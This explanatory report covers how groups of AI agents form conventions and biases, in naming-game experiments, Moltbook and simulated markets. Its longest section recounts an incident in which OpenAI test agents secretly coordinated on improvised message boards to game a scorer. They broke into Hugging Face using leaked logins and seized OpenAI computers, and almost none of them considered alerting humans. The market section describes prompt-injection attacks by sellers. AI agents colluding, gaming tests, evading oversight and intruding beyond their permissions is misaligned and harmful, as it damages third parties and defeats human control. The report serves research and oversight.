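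Groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters had settled on one letter by round 15 with three of the models, but took longer with Llama 2. In the team's later studies, a round has as many games as there are agents. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents reached agreement in a similar number of rounds.

### A bias that single agents do not show

M wins more often than Q, even though the two are equally good, and the hand-played game shows why. After round 2, agent B had failed twice and had last heard M, so it picked M with 85% probability. If Q and M had been swapped throughout the game, B would have last heard Q but picked it with only 45% probability. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, an agent picks M 56% of the time in its third game. This small lead grows because an agent that hears M more often also matches on M more often.

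| Model | Single agents that pick M first | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the percentages differs significantly from 50%. The result for Claude is weaker than the others, since a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The results also depend on which letters are used, since Llama 3 groups always chose X over Y but split 24 to 16 between F and J.

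A safety test that asks one agent for its first choice would miss this bias. A test that gives the agent different histories and records its answers might catch it, since Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias this way. But the tester would also have to know which histories will occur. Llama 3.1 agents leaned slightly towards Q in their second game, so a tester who stopped there would have predicted the wrong winner.

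In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeated the game with eleven pairs of real words from a test for stereotypes. They recorded the probability of each answer for all 1,365 possible histories of up to five games, so they could simulate large groups without running the models each time. They tested Llama 3.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

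Some groups settled on the word their members had initially disfavoured. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Outcomes were also more consistent in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the smallest groups shown settled on "African" in 63% of runs, and the largest did so in every run. A developer who tests only a handful of agents could therefore see a mixed result and fail to predict what a thousand would do.

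### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Once a group has settled on M, an agent that picks Q gets −50 points instead of 100. An agent that cares only about points should switch to Q only when it expects more than half of its partners to pick Q. To test how firmly conventions hold, Flint Ashery and colleagues added a committed minority of agents that always pick the other letter. They looked for the smallest minority that made the whole group switch.

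| Model | Group size | Needed to replace M with Q | Needed to replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. The zero for Llama 3.1 means a group that started out agreeing on Q drifted to M on its own. For most models, a switch counted only if it happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might succeed if it had longer. The Llama 3 agents remembered only three games, which makes their low thresholds hard to compare with the rest.

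Most thresholds are below half because an agent sees only its own recent games. Suppose each agent follows the majority of its last five partners. With 5 committed agents out of 24, about 7% of the others have at any moment seen Q from at least three of their last five partners. They start picking Q too, so other agents see it more often. With a single committed agent, the figure is below 0.1%, and the convention usually survives. The real models don't follow such a simple rule, but the same feedback occurs.

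The threshold also depends on where the committed agents are in the network. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the recorded probabilities to simulate 10,000 agents that could each meet only their neighbours. In the most uneven network, where a few agents had very many neighbours, the median threshold was 3% if the committed agents held those well-connected positions, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest neighbours. An agent that hands out work to many others would be well connected.

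Tests in which any agent could meet any other often made conventions look more stable than they were. In such a test, replacing the word that Phi-4 groups favoured took 29% of the agents, but it took only 13% when each agent had four neighbours. For Llama 3.1, the share rose from 24% to 31%, so the effect of a network has to be measured for each model.

These thresholds measure how entrenched a convention is. Correcting one agent or a few has no lasting effect, because the others soon pull them back. In a group of 24 Llama 2 agents, someone who wanted to replace M would have to control 16. Someone who owned all 24 could easily do that by clearing their memories or writing Q into their prompts. The convention becomes hard to correct when the agents belong to many owners, none of whom controls enough to reach the threshold. A low threshold makes correction easier, but it also lets a small group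 of hostile agents impose their own convention.

### Whether the models already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the models formed conventions in any interesting sense. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game and the best move after a match, which is to repeat it. The models may therefore have been reproducing research from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also found a rule in the simulation code that narrows an agent's list of names after a match, which in their view makes agreement trivial.

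Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) report in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that every model they asked assumed it was playing against one partner. An agent that followed the textbook advice to stick to its first successful letter would hinder agreement in a group, because different pairs would get stuck on different letters.

The later simulations by Flint and colleagues answer the point about the code better. Their agents only added the newest game to their memory and dropped the oldest, and nearly all groups still agreed. Recalling the research could not explain the bias either, since no textbook predicts that groups will choose M over Q. The criticism does weaken any claim that the models behave like people, who may reach agreement for other reasons. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention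 Tipping* (2026) calls simulations of society with language models "an emerging but still unreliable methodology" and uses simpler programs instead. This unreliability is a good reason not to use the models as stand-ins for people, but it matters less in research on the models themselves.

### From letters to opinions

The experiments show that a group can settle on a letter its members did not prefer. That is only part of what a misaligned objective involves, since a letter is not an objective and nobody is worse off if the group uses M instead of Q. The points are worth nothing outside the prompt, and each group consisted of copies of one model with the same instructions. Deployed agents have different tools, instructions and owners, and their tasks usually make some choices better than others. A tendency that decides between two equally good letters might be too weak to make an agent accept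 a worse result for its user.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tests opinions, which are somewhat closer to real aims, using newer models, including GPT-5 mini. It measures how likely a group is to move towards an opinion given how many members already hold it, and separates the majority's influence from the model's own leaning. As group size increased from 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence stayed the same or grew slightly, while the model's own leaning tended to weaken. Larger groups were therefore at least as likely to end up with an opinion that their model would not otherwise favour. This still doesn't show that agents would act on such opinions, because stating an opinion has no consequences for them.

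### Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and offered a chance to look for conventions outside the laboratory. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some posts announced a religion called "Crustafarianism", and others seemed to show agents inventing a private language. Journalists and well-known technologists took these posts as signs of an emerging machine society.

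People probably produced much of this. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. A flaw in the site also let people post as any agent.

Li then tried to use the timing of posts to tell which agents acted without human prompting. Most of them used software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, while a person can prompt it at any moment. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, which suggests that a timer woke the agent. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give 1.3, which suggests that a person prompted it.

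Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and looked autonomous, 54.8% scored above 1 and looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral themes and found that none started with a clearly autonomous agent.

The method can misclassify accounts in both directions. An agent on a laptop that its owner often closes would post irregularly without any prompting, while an agent whose personality was written by a person can still post regularly on a timer. A 44-hour shutdown of the site provided a partial check, because every owner had to reconnect their agent by hand afterwards. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, compared with 36.9% overall. This shows that the owners of irregular accounts were paying attention, but not that they wrote the posts.

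Researchers disagree about whether shared norms formed. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that the average content of posts soon stopped changing, but individual posts remained as varied as before. Agents barely responded to feedback or to the agents they talked to, and none had lasting influence. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and concluded that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities.

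Both results can be right if small communities developed their own habits while the site as a whole agreed on nothing. But if people were prompting a large share of the agents, neither result is strong evidence of how agents behave on their own. Some of the apparent norms may also be plain copying, because a study that Li cites found that roughly a third of all messages were duplicates of viral templates.

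Moltbook is a poor test of the naming game. An agent in the game loses points whenever it fails to match its partner, but agents on Moltbook lost nothing by ignoring each other. Their conversations were also shallow, with 93.8% of comments replying directly to a post rather than to another comment. The lack of agreement across the site suggests that gathering many agents in one place is not enough to produce a convention. They also need something to gain from agreeing, as agents with a shared task have, and as OpenAI's agents had in July 2026.

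## Test markets where AI agents buy and sell

Agents on Moltbook had little to gain from one another, but in a market each agent spends or earns money for its owner. The pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues only sold, and a formula stood in for the customers. When agents also buy, the way they choose determines which sellers succeed, so sellers have a reason to adapt to it.

### A simulated market for meals and builders

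*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Microsoft, describes a simulated market in which language models act for both buyers and sellers. Each customer has an agent that looks for a Mexican meal or a building contractor, and each business has an agent that answers enquiries. The customers and businesses are invented, and the larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

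A purchase starts when the customer's agent searches a catalogue of names and descriptions. It then writes to some of the businesses, for example to ask about prices or parking. A business's agent can reply with a message or with a formal offer that lists items and prices. The customer's agent accepts an offer by paying for it.

Bansal and colleagues measured what each customer gained:

gain = value × fit − price

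Fit is 1 if the order meets all the customer's requests, including extras such as outdoor seating, and 0 otherwise. The value is set at twice the average price of the requested items. If a customer wants dishes that usually cost €12, the value is €24. She gains €14 if she pays €10 at a restaurant that meets all her requests, but loses €10 if she wanted outdoor seating and the restaurant has none. Customer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses.

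The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and a few smaller open models. Stronger models have since replaced all of these. With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models achieved higher welfare than a rule that picks the cheapest business with the right items but ignores the extras. When the researchers supplied the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came close to the highest possible welfare.

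When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare in the restaurant market fell by about 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65% with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, even when the search returned many. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to contact unsuitable businesses, whose offers sometimes arrived first.

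The tests also included dishonest descriptions. Some businesses claimed fake awards, invented thousands of happy customers or warned of food poisoning at other restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the agent in ordinary text, such as a false system message that it must always choose this restaurant. Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini mostly did too, although the strongest injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two of the small models often sent all their payments to the business that used prompt injection. Fake awards and invented popularity also misled the small models.

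### How much the first offer gains

The order in which offers arrived had a much more consistent effect. Every model favoured the first offer, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time, and rarely accepted the third. In some tests, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. GPT-4.1 showed a weaker preference when choosing contractors. It accepted first offers 4.5 times as often as third offers (60% versus 13.3%).

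They call this an advantage of speed over quality. The percentages show that early offers win, but not how much better a late offer would have to be to beat an early one. Accepting the first good offer can be sensible for a person who might otherwise spend an evening on the phone, but it makes less sense for an agent that would lose almost nothing by waiting a few seconds.

Two later studies also examine the order of offers. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the first offer in a market of GPT and Gemini agents pulled later offers towards it, even those from the other side of the market, which had no need to match it. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, counts a model's preferences as measurable only after the model shows it can overcome the first-offer effect.

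### Why sellers would pay for speed

In an invented example, restaurants A and B make the same meal at a cost of €8, and each of 100 customers values it at €24. A is expensive but replies quickly.

| | Restaurant A | Restaurant B |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reply | 2 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Price | €14 | €10 |
| Customer's gain per meal | €10 | €14 |
| Sales if agents compare both offers | 0 | 100 |
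| Sales if the first offer wins 90% of the time | 90 | 10 |

Customers gain €1,400 in total if their agents compare offers, but only €1,040 if they accept the first offer 90% of the time. B's daily profit then falls from €200 to €20. Cutting its price to €9 would reduce its profit further, because it would still sell only ten meals and earn €1 on each. Software that let B reply before A would raise its profit to €180.

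If the first offer wins with probability *p*, replying first instead of second is worth this much to B per day:

200 × (2*p* − 1) euros

That comes to €160 when *p* is 90% and €40 when it is 60%. If the software costs €100 a day, B should buy it only if *p* is above 75%. The size of the bias therefore determines whether a race for speed starts.

Once B is faster, A loses 80 sales at €6 each, or €480 a day, so A has an even stronger reason to get ahead again. None of this spending makes the meals better or cheaper. B could also raise its price to €14 without losing sales, as long as agents choose by the order of offers and not by price.

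Bansal and colleagues predict such a race but could not observe one, because the businesses in their market didn't learn from past sales or invest in anything. Their experiment is therefore evidence for the bias but not for how sellers would respond to it. Real sellers do pay for speed when it is profitable. The fast online retailers studied by Brown and MacKay did so, although they gained by changing prices more often, not by replying sooner.

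### A preference for text written by AI

Agents may also favour some sellers because of how those sellers write. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) adapted a method from research on job discrimination, in which employers receive matching applications under different names. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write their own versions. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced each human description to a plain list of features for the models to write from, so both versions described the same product. The five models then chose between the human and AI versions, seeing each pair in both orders.

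The table shows how often models and people chose the item with the AI-written description.

| | Models, text by GPT-4 | People, text by GPT-4 | Models, text by GPT-3.5 | People, text by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The study used human judges to check whether the AI versions were simply better. Laurito and colleagues count only the difference between the models' preferences and people's as bias. This difference is very large for products, smaller for papers, and absent for films described by GPT-3.5. The human figures are rough because there were only 13 judges, six for each type of item.

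In the published letter *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) questioned whether the models were reacting to AI authorship, since nothing told them who had written each text. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) accepted that the models may simply favor a certain style, but pointed out that this would harm human sellers just as much and that style is poor evidence of a product's quality.

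*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed the original data to test whether each model prefers its own writing or all of them like AI writing in general. It compared how often models chose their own texts and each other's, adjusting for how appealing each model's texts were and how readily each model chose AI text. Models chose their own texts only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be chance. The data could reliably reveal only a difference of about 3.4 points or more, so a small preference for their own writing may exist.

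By contrast, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* found that models preferred résumés they had written to those written by humans or other models. They chose their own over human résumés at rates between 68% and 92%. If that holds in hiring generally, applicants would gain by guessing which model an employer uses. The product data fit a shared preference for AI-written text better, in which case one AI-written description would appeal to every buyer's agent.

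### When human sellers would switch to AI text

The figures for products give a rough idea of when a seller should start using AI. Suppose a share *m* of customers let an agent choose and the rest choose for themselves. Against an equally good product with a human-written description, a product described by GPT-4 would win this share of sales:

0.89 × *m* + 0.36 × (1 − *m*)

This is more than half once *m* exceeds about 26%. Sellers would then gain from using AI descriptions even though nearly three quarters of customers read the descriptions themselves and mostly prefer the human-written ones. The true threshold could be quite different because there were so few human judges, but it is probably well below half if people's dislike of the AI text really is weaker than the models' preference for it.

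After every seller has switched, none has an advantage over the others, but any seller that goes back to writing its own descriptions loses sales. This entrenchment requires only that the buyers' agents prefer the same kind of description. They need no contact with each other, so their behaviour is correlated rather than coordinated.

Laurito and colleagues call the cost of access to a good model a "gate tax" on people who want to sell something. They also describe a more speculative future in which AI companies keep their best models for their own businesses. Human sellers could not buy access to those models, and agents might gradually come to trade mostly with each other.

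### Claude agents trading for Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real goods and money. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco, each with a budget of $100, told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted advertisements and haggled on Slack without anyone approving the deals. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that gave an employee the same model of snowboard he already owned. The employees exchanged the goods in person.

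Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, though only one run led to real exchanges. Every agent in that run and one other used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two runs, each employee had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Opus, the stronger model, got better deals than Haiku. Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The price differences come from comparing all four runs, so they mostly reflect deals that nobody carried out. Anthropic says they may be somewhat too large if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

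The employees barely noticed the difference between the models' deals, rating Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could be due to chance. Customers may also fail to notice first-offer bias. A customer who never sees the offers her agent ignored has no reason to complain or change agents, so competition between agents may do little to correct the bias.

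### What could correct these biases

Better models may not be enough to prevent failures in agent markets. Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation best in the simulated market, but it was also one of the two models that sometimes accepted every first offer. Resisting manipulation and comparing offers seem to be separate skills. The test included only models from 2025 and earlier, so it can't show whether later ones have improved.

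Training aimed at the problem looks more promising. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a selling agent that faced three buyers with opening bids between $9.00 and $10.50. Before training, the agent pursued the buyer with the highest opening bid, who could pay up to $25.40, and never approached another who could pay $40.11. After training by trial and error, it quoted the list price of $34.99 to all three before settling on one. The untrained agent favored the highest opening bid rather than the earliest, so its fault is related but not identical.

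Better instructions are the easiest remedy, but researchers have only partly tested them. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, compared two prompts for writing product descriptions, one of which did not ask for text that would attract buyers. GPT-4 chose the AI-written descriptions 88% of the time with one prompt and 87% with the other. But the researchers always used the same prompt for choosing and never told the models to ignore style. Such an instruction might well work, since Hansen and Lee's trading agents changed their behaviour considerably after a short explanation of when herding was profitable. In Anthropic's market, though, telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales.

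Platforms could also control the order of offers. A marketplace might collect replies for 30 seconds and then show them together in random order, so that replying faster would bring no advantage. Bansal and colleagues provide indirect support for this, finding that when a search listed three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini chose each about equally often. But those were search results, not offers, and list order affected older models more. In the runs that Żatuchin could check, the order of the two descriptions alone decided the choice for a median of 40% of items.

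Random order would still stop the race for speed, even if agents kept favouring whatever came first. In the restaurant example, A and B would each come first half the time and each sell 50 meals. Customers would gain €1,200, which recovers less than half of what they lost through the bias. Recovering the rest would require agents that compare offers. Anthropic's market called on agents in random order, but the company did not run a version in which speed counted, so we can't tell from its results how much the random order helped.

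To reduce the preference for AI text, a platform could rewrite every description in one style. Żatuchin cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which rewriting two answers in the same style reduced a model's preference for its own answer by a third to a half. Sellers would no longer need to buy a writing tool, but they would depend on the platform's model to describe their goods accurately.

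## The unsanctioned cooperation of OpenAI's agents in July 2026

Anthropic wanted the agents in its market to deal with one another, but OpenAI had meant to keep some of its agents apart. In July 2026, without any person telling them to, those agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' messages and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the three work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with a longer technical report.

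### An impossible test and a shared message board

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can attack software. In each task, an agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. From 7 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough computing budget to run for days. It ran the agents without many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

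Many of the tasks probably had no solution. The test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% didn't, and OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up and instead looked for other ways to get a passing score. Some noticed that they could leave text for one another in an internal service that they all used to install software.

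At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 posted a request for help there. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed what followed:

| Time since the first message | Agents that had posted | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 53 | 1,188 |
| 6 hours | 76 | 1,953 |
| 5 days | about 1,200 | over 70,000, including files |

The number of agents using the board grew from one to 53 in three hours, doubling about every half hour. It grew by less than half over the next three hours, then rose steeply again after OpenAI started more agents on 10 and 11 July. The board's growth therefore depended on the supply of new agents as well as on how fast word spread.

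Even 1,200 agents using the board would be only 6% of the total if OpenAI started 20,000, and a smaller share if it started more. Most of the agents that used it had already looked for a way around their task, so their readiness to cooperate is weak evidence about the rest.

### Orders, rules and mailboxes

The early messages were mostly questions. Later ones mostly shared information, and dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks began working on joint projects. Their main aim was to find a general way to make the automatic scorer mark impossible tasks as passed.

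One agent with a large budget acted as a coordinator. It sent roughly 20% of all work assignments on 9 July. Its share had fallen to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

The agents also made rules for using shared files and tools. An agent could claim a job as its "owner", post HOLD to make others wait, or post VETO to block a plan. In one team, only the owner of a file was supposed to replace it. When the file disappeared and the owner didn't answer, a second agent looked up how long the team had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the second agent.

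Personal mailboxes show how such a custom caught on. An agent created the first one on the evening of 9 July, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent apparently came up with the idea independently, because the main list had become too long to read easily. A few agents working on the same task used its mailbox. Others copied the idea, and one later mailbox collected 124 entries. Unlike a letter in the naming game, a mailbox solved a real problem, which probably helped it spread.

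The rules often failed. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, but none did. Agents overwrote each other's work, and some ignored requests to pause. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. At least 19 agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, but one agent acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

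It is unclear how much the agents achieved by organising. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. They also note that the agents had not found the general trick they were looking for by 13 July, and that some of the coordination may only have distracted them.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

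Some projects needed experiments that could crash an agent's run or make its task impossible to finish. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One recruiter told a hesitant agent that the result would save "hundreds" of others. In an early case, an agent announced a dangerous experiment and never posted again. The others waited about ten minutes, concluded that it would not return, and warned against repeating the experiment.

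The volunteers' reasoning often mentions helping peers, but it also shows that many expected to fail anyway. Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of passing its own task, and an experiment that would end its run raises the chances of *n* other agents by *g* each. An agent that values every agent's success equally should volunteer if

*n* × *g* > *p*

If, to use invented numbers, 300 other agents would each gain 0.1 percentage points, the left side is 0.3, so an agent with a 5% chance of passing should volunteer and one with a 60% chance should not. An agent that cares only about its own task should never volunteer, so the sacrifices suggest some concern for the group. But the agents that made them gave up little, and not every agent volunteered. The agent that had invented one type of risky experiment set one up for its own run, then removed it minutes before the end because it judged the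 danger to its own task too great.

### How the attack spread

On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 asked whether anyone had login details for Hugging Face, where it had seen a dataset that might help. On 10 July, another agent found working login details that users had accidentally exposed online, and it posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal private data.

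Before this success, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack, and within hours the share was over 90%. That figure covers the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and some of them may have helped only briefly. Agents that arrived during the attack also joined very quickly. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the traffic on the board was about Hugging Face.

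OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to look up solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think most agents were hoping to learn how the scorer worked. In their classification of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, so most had both motives. Only 25 had a direct assignment or were following a division of labour. A language model did the classification, and the investigators had no time to check it closely.

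Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but most of them carried on. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This looks like strategic complementarity, since others' participation had become a reason to join. In another case, an agent stopped because it had no permission to attack a real company's systems. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation.

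A few agents left the board after reading about the attack, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulative. But a search of about 1,300 agent records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

The agents had similar tasks and nearly all ran on the same model, so some of their behaviour was alike without any communication. In May, during training, an agent had used somebody's exposed login on Hugging Face to search for a missing file, apparently on its own initiative. A few agents might have tried something similar in July even without the board. But without messages, it is much harder to explain why hundreds of agents abandoned other projects within hours of one agent's success.

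### An aim that outlived its first agents

The board's work could continue as its agents changed because newcomers learned from earlier agents and their notes, much as new members of a student society do. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 introduced itself and mentioned its much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes on findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer took over the research and became the coordinator that assigned work to many other agents. Different agents took the lead when the attack on Hugging Face began.

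These agents could pursue the aim without having chosen it. A new agent with an impossible task found a list of projects, a reason for each, and often a request addressed to agents like itself. OpenAI's instructions allowed only one way of solving a task, so the joint project was a fully misaligned objective.

The agents also passed on a mistake. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out a shortcut to the correct answers. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would reject any answer they had not found in the intended way. OpenAI's version did not check how answers were found. According to both accounts, submitting the answers they already had would have been enough, and the days of further work, including the attack, could not have improved their scores.

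The mistake may have survived partly because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it couldn't tell the others whether it had passed. The Q-learning investors in the fund experiment similarly learned nothing about an option once they stopped choosing it. Each newcomer to the board could read the warning in dozens of messages, which made it look well established.

This was entrenchment on a small scale. An agent had little reason to leave the board, because it would have gone back to a task it could not solve. No human was reading the messages, so nobody corrected the aim or the mistake.

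### Why it stopped

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven main coordinators of the attack identified by Wijk and colleagues were gone. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that something outside the agents' control ended the runs. The attack had also produced little that was useful for fooling the scorer. On 13 July, Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. There is no sign that the group decided to abandon its aim.

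Removing the messages alone had not stopped the activity. Agents had used an earlier board since May, and their heavy traffic crashed the shared service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased that board, but agents had a new one by 8 July. OpenAI explains that the research model behind most of the activity had gone through training while the earlier board existed, and that training had rewarded the use of improvised channels. The model therefore kept the habit after the messages were erased.

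Later agents rediscovered the July board and adopted its system of signatures. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the service. OpenAI finally ended the activity with a much broader shutdown. It stopped the tests, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and by 25 July had stopped all use of the research model. This was possible because one company owned all the agents.

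### The agents' timeline and the human one

The table sets the agents' actions beside those of the people responsible for the systems.

| July 2026 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | Crash the shared service | OpenAI investigates, rebuilds the service and restarts the tests |
| 8 | Start the main board at about 23:00 | |
| 9 | Grow to over 50 within three hours; hand over the research after ten | |
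| 10 | Find exposed login details for Hugging Face | |
| 11 | Break into Hugging Face's servers | |
| 12 | Extend the attack; many stop running | |
| 13 | Lose access to Hugging Face; turn to OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 | | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 | Gain control of a group of OpenAI's computers | An alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 | | OpenAI links its agents to the attack |
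| 21 | | OpenAI discloses its role |

The agents took about 19 hours to get from the exposed login details to the first private data. Hugging Face's oversight delay, from that moment to the lockout, was around two days. OpenAI's was about eleven days, from the first message on the July board to the shutdown.

The 70,000 messages and files were spread over the 121 hours between 23:00 on 8 July and the end of 13 July, a modest pace of about 580 an hour. At ten seconds each, one person could read 360 an hour and would fall further and further behind. Reading everything would take that person 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. Two people reading at once could have kept up with the average pace, though not with the busiest hours. Ten seconds is optimistic, because the messages were full of abbreviations and some files were long.

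Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That is about one action every 12 seconds, far slower than share trading.

Speed therefore explains only part of the delay. As at Knight Capital, people had time to respond but did not recognise the danger. An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an improvised board, and decided they did not need to stop the test. After the crash in July, the leaders of the response did not understand what the messages between agents meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others.

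OpenAI now uses other models to monitor its agents' reasoning in tests of this kind. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At July's average rate, agents would send about 290 messages in that time. The company says its present system would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI knew about this incident when it improved the system, so the system may be less effective at detecting a different kind of failure.

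### How far the evidence reaches

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, agreed with them on seven questions, and could remove any non-public information from their text. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. They admit that they considered whether a harsh account might deter other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced their drafting, though they stand by the findings.

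A larger problem was the amount of material. Many of the 1,300 records ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If each record had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours to read them all. Wijk and colleagues therefore left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that these agents made mistakes, may have judged the behaviour too charitably and may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. The basic facts are more certain because the messages survive. The investigators took a random sample of 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that sent them.

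It is less clear whether agents in ordinary use would behave like this. About 95% of the attackers ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents often understood each other's cryptic messages immediately, perhaps because they were so similar. Agents from different companies might find this harder. Most users also don't give agents impossible tasks and let them work for days, although broken tasks do occur in real work.

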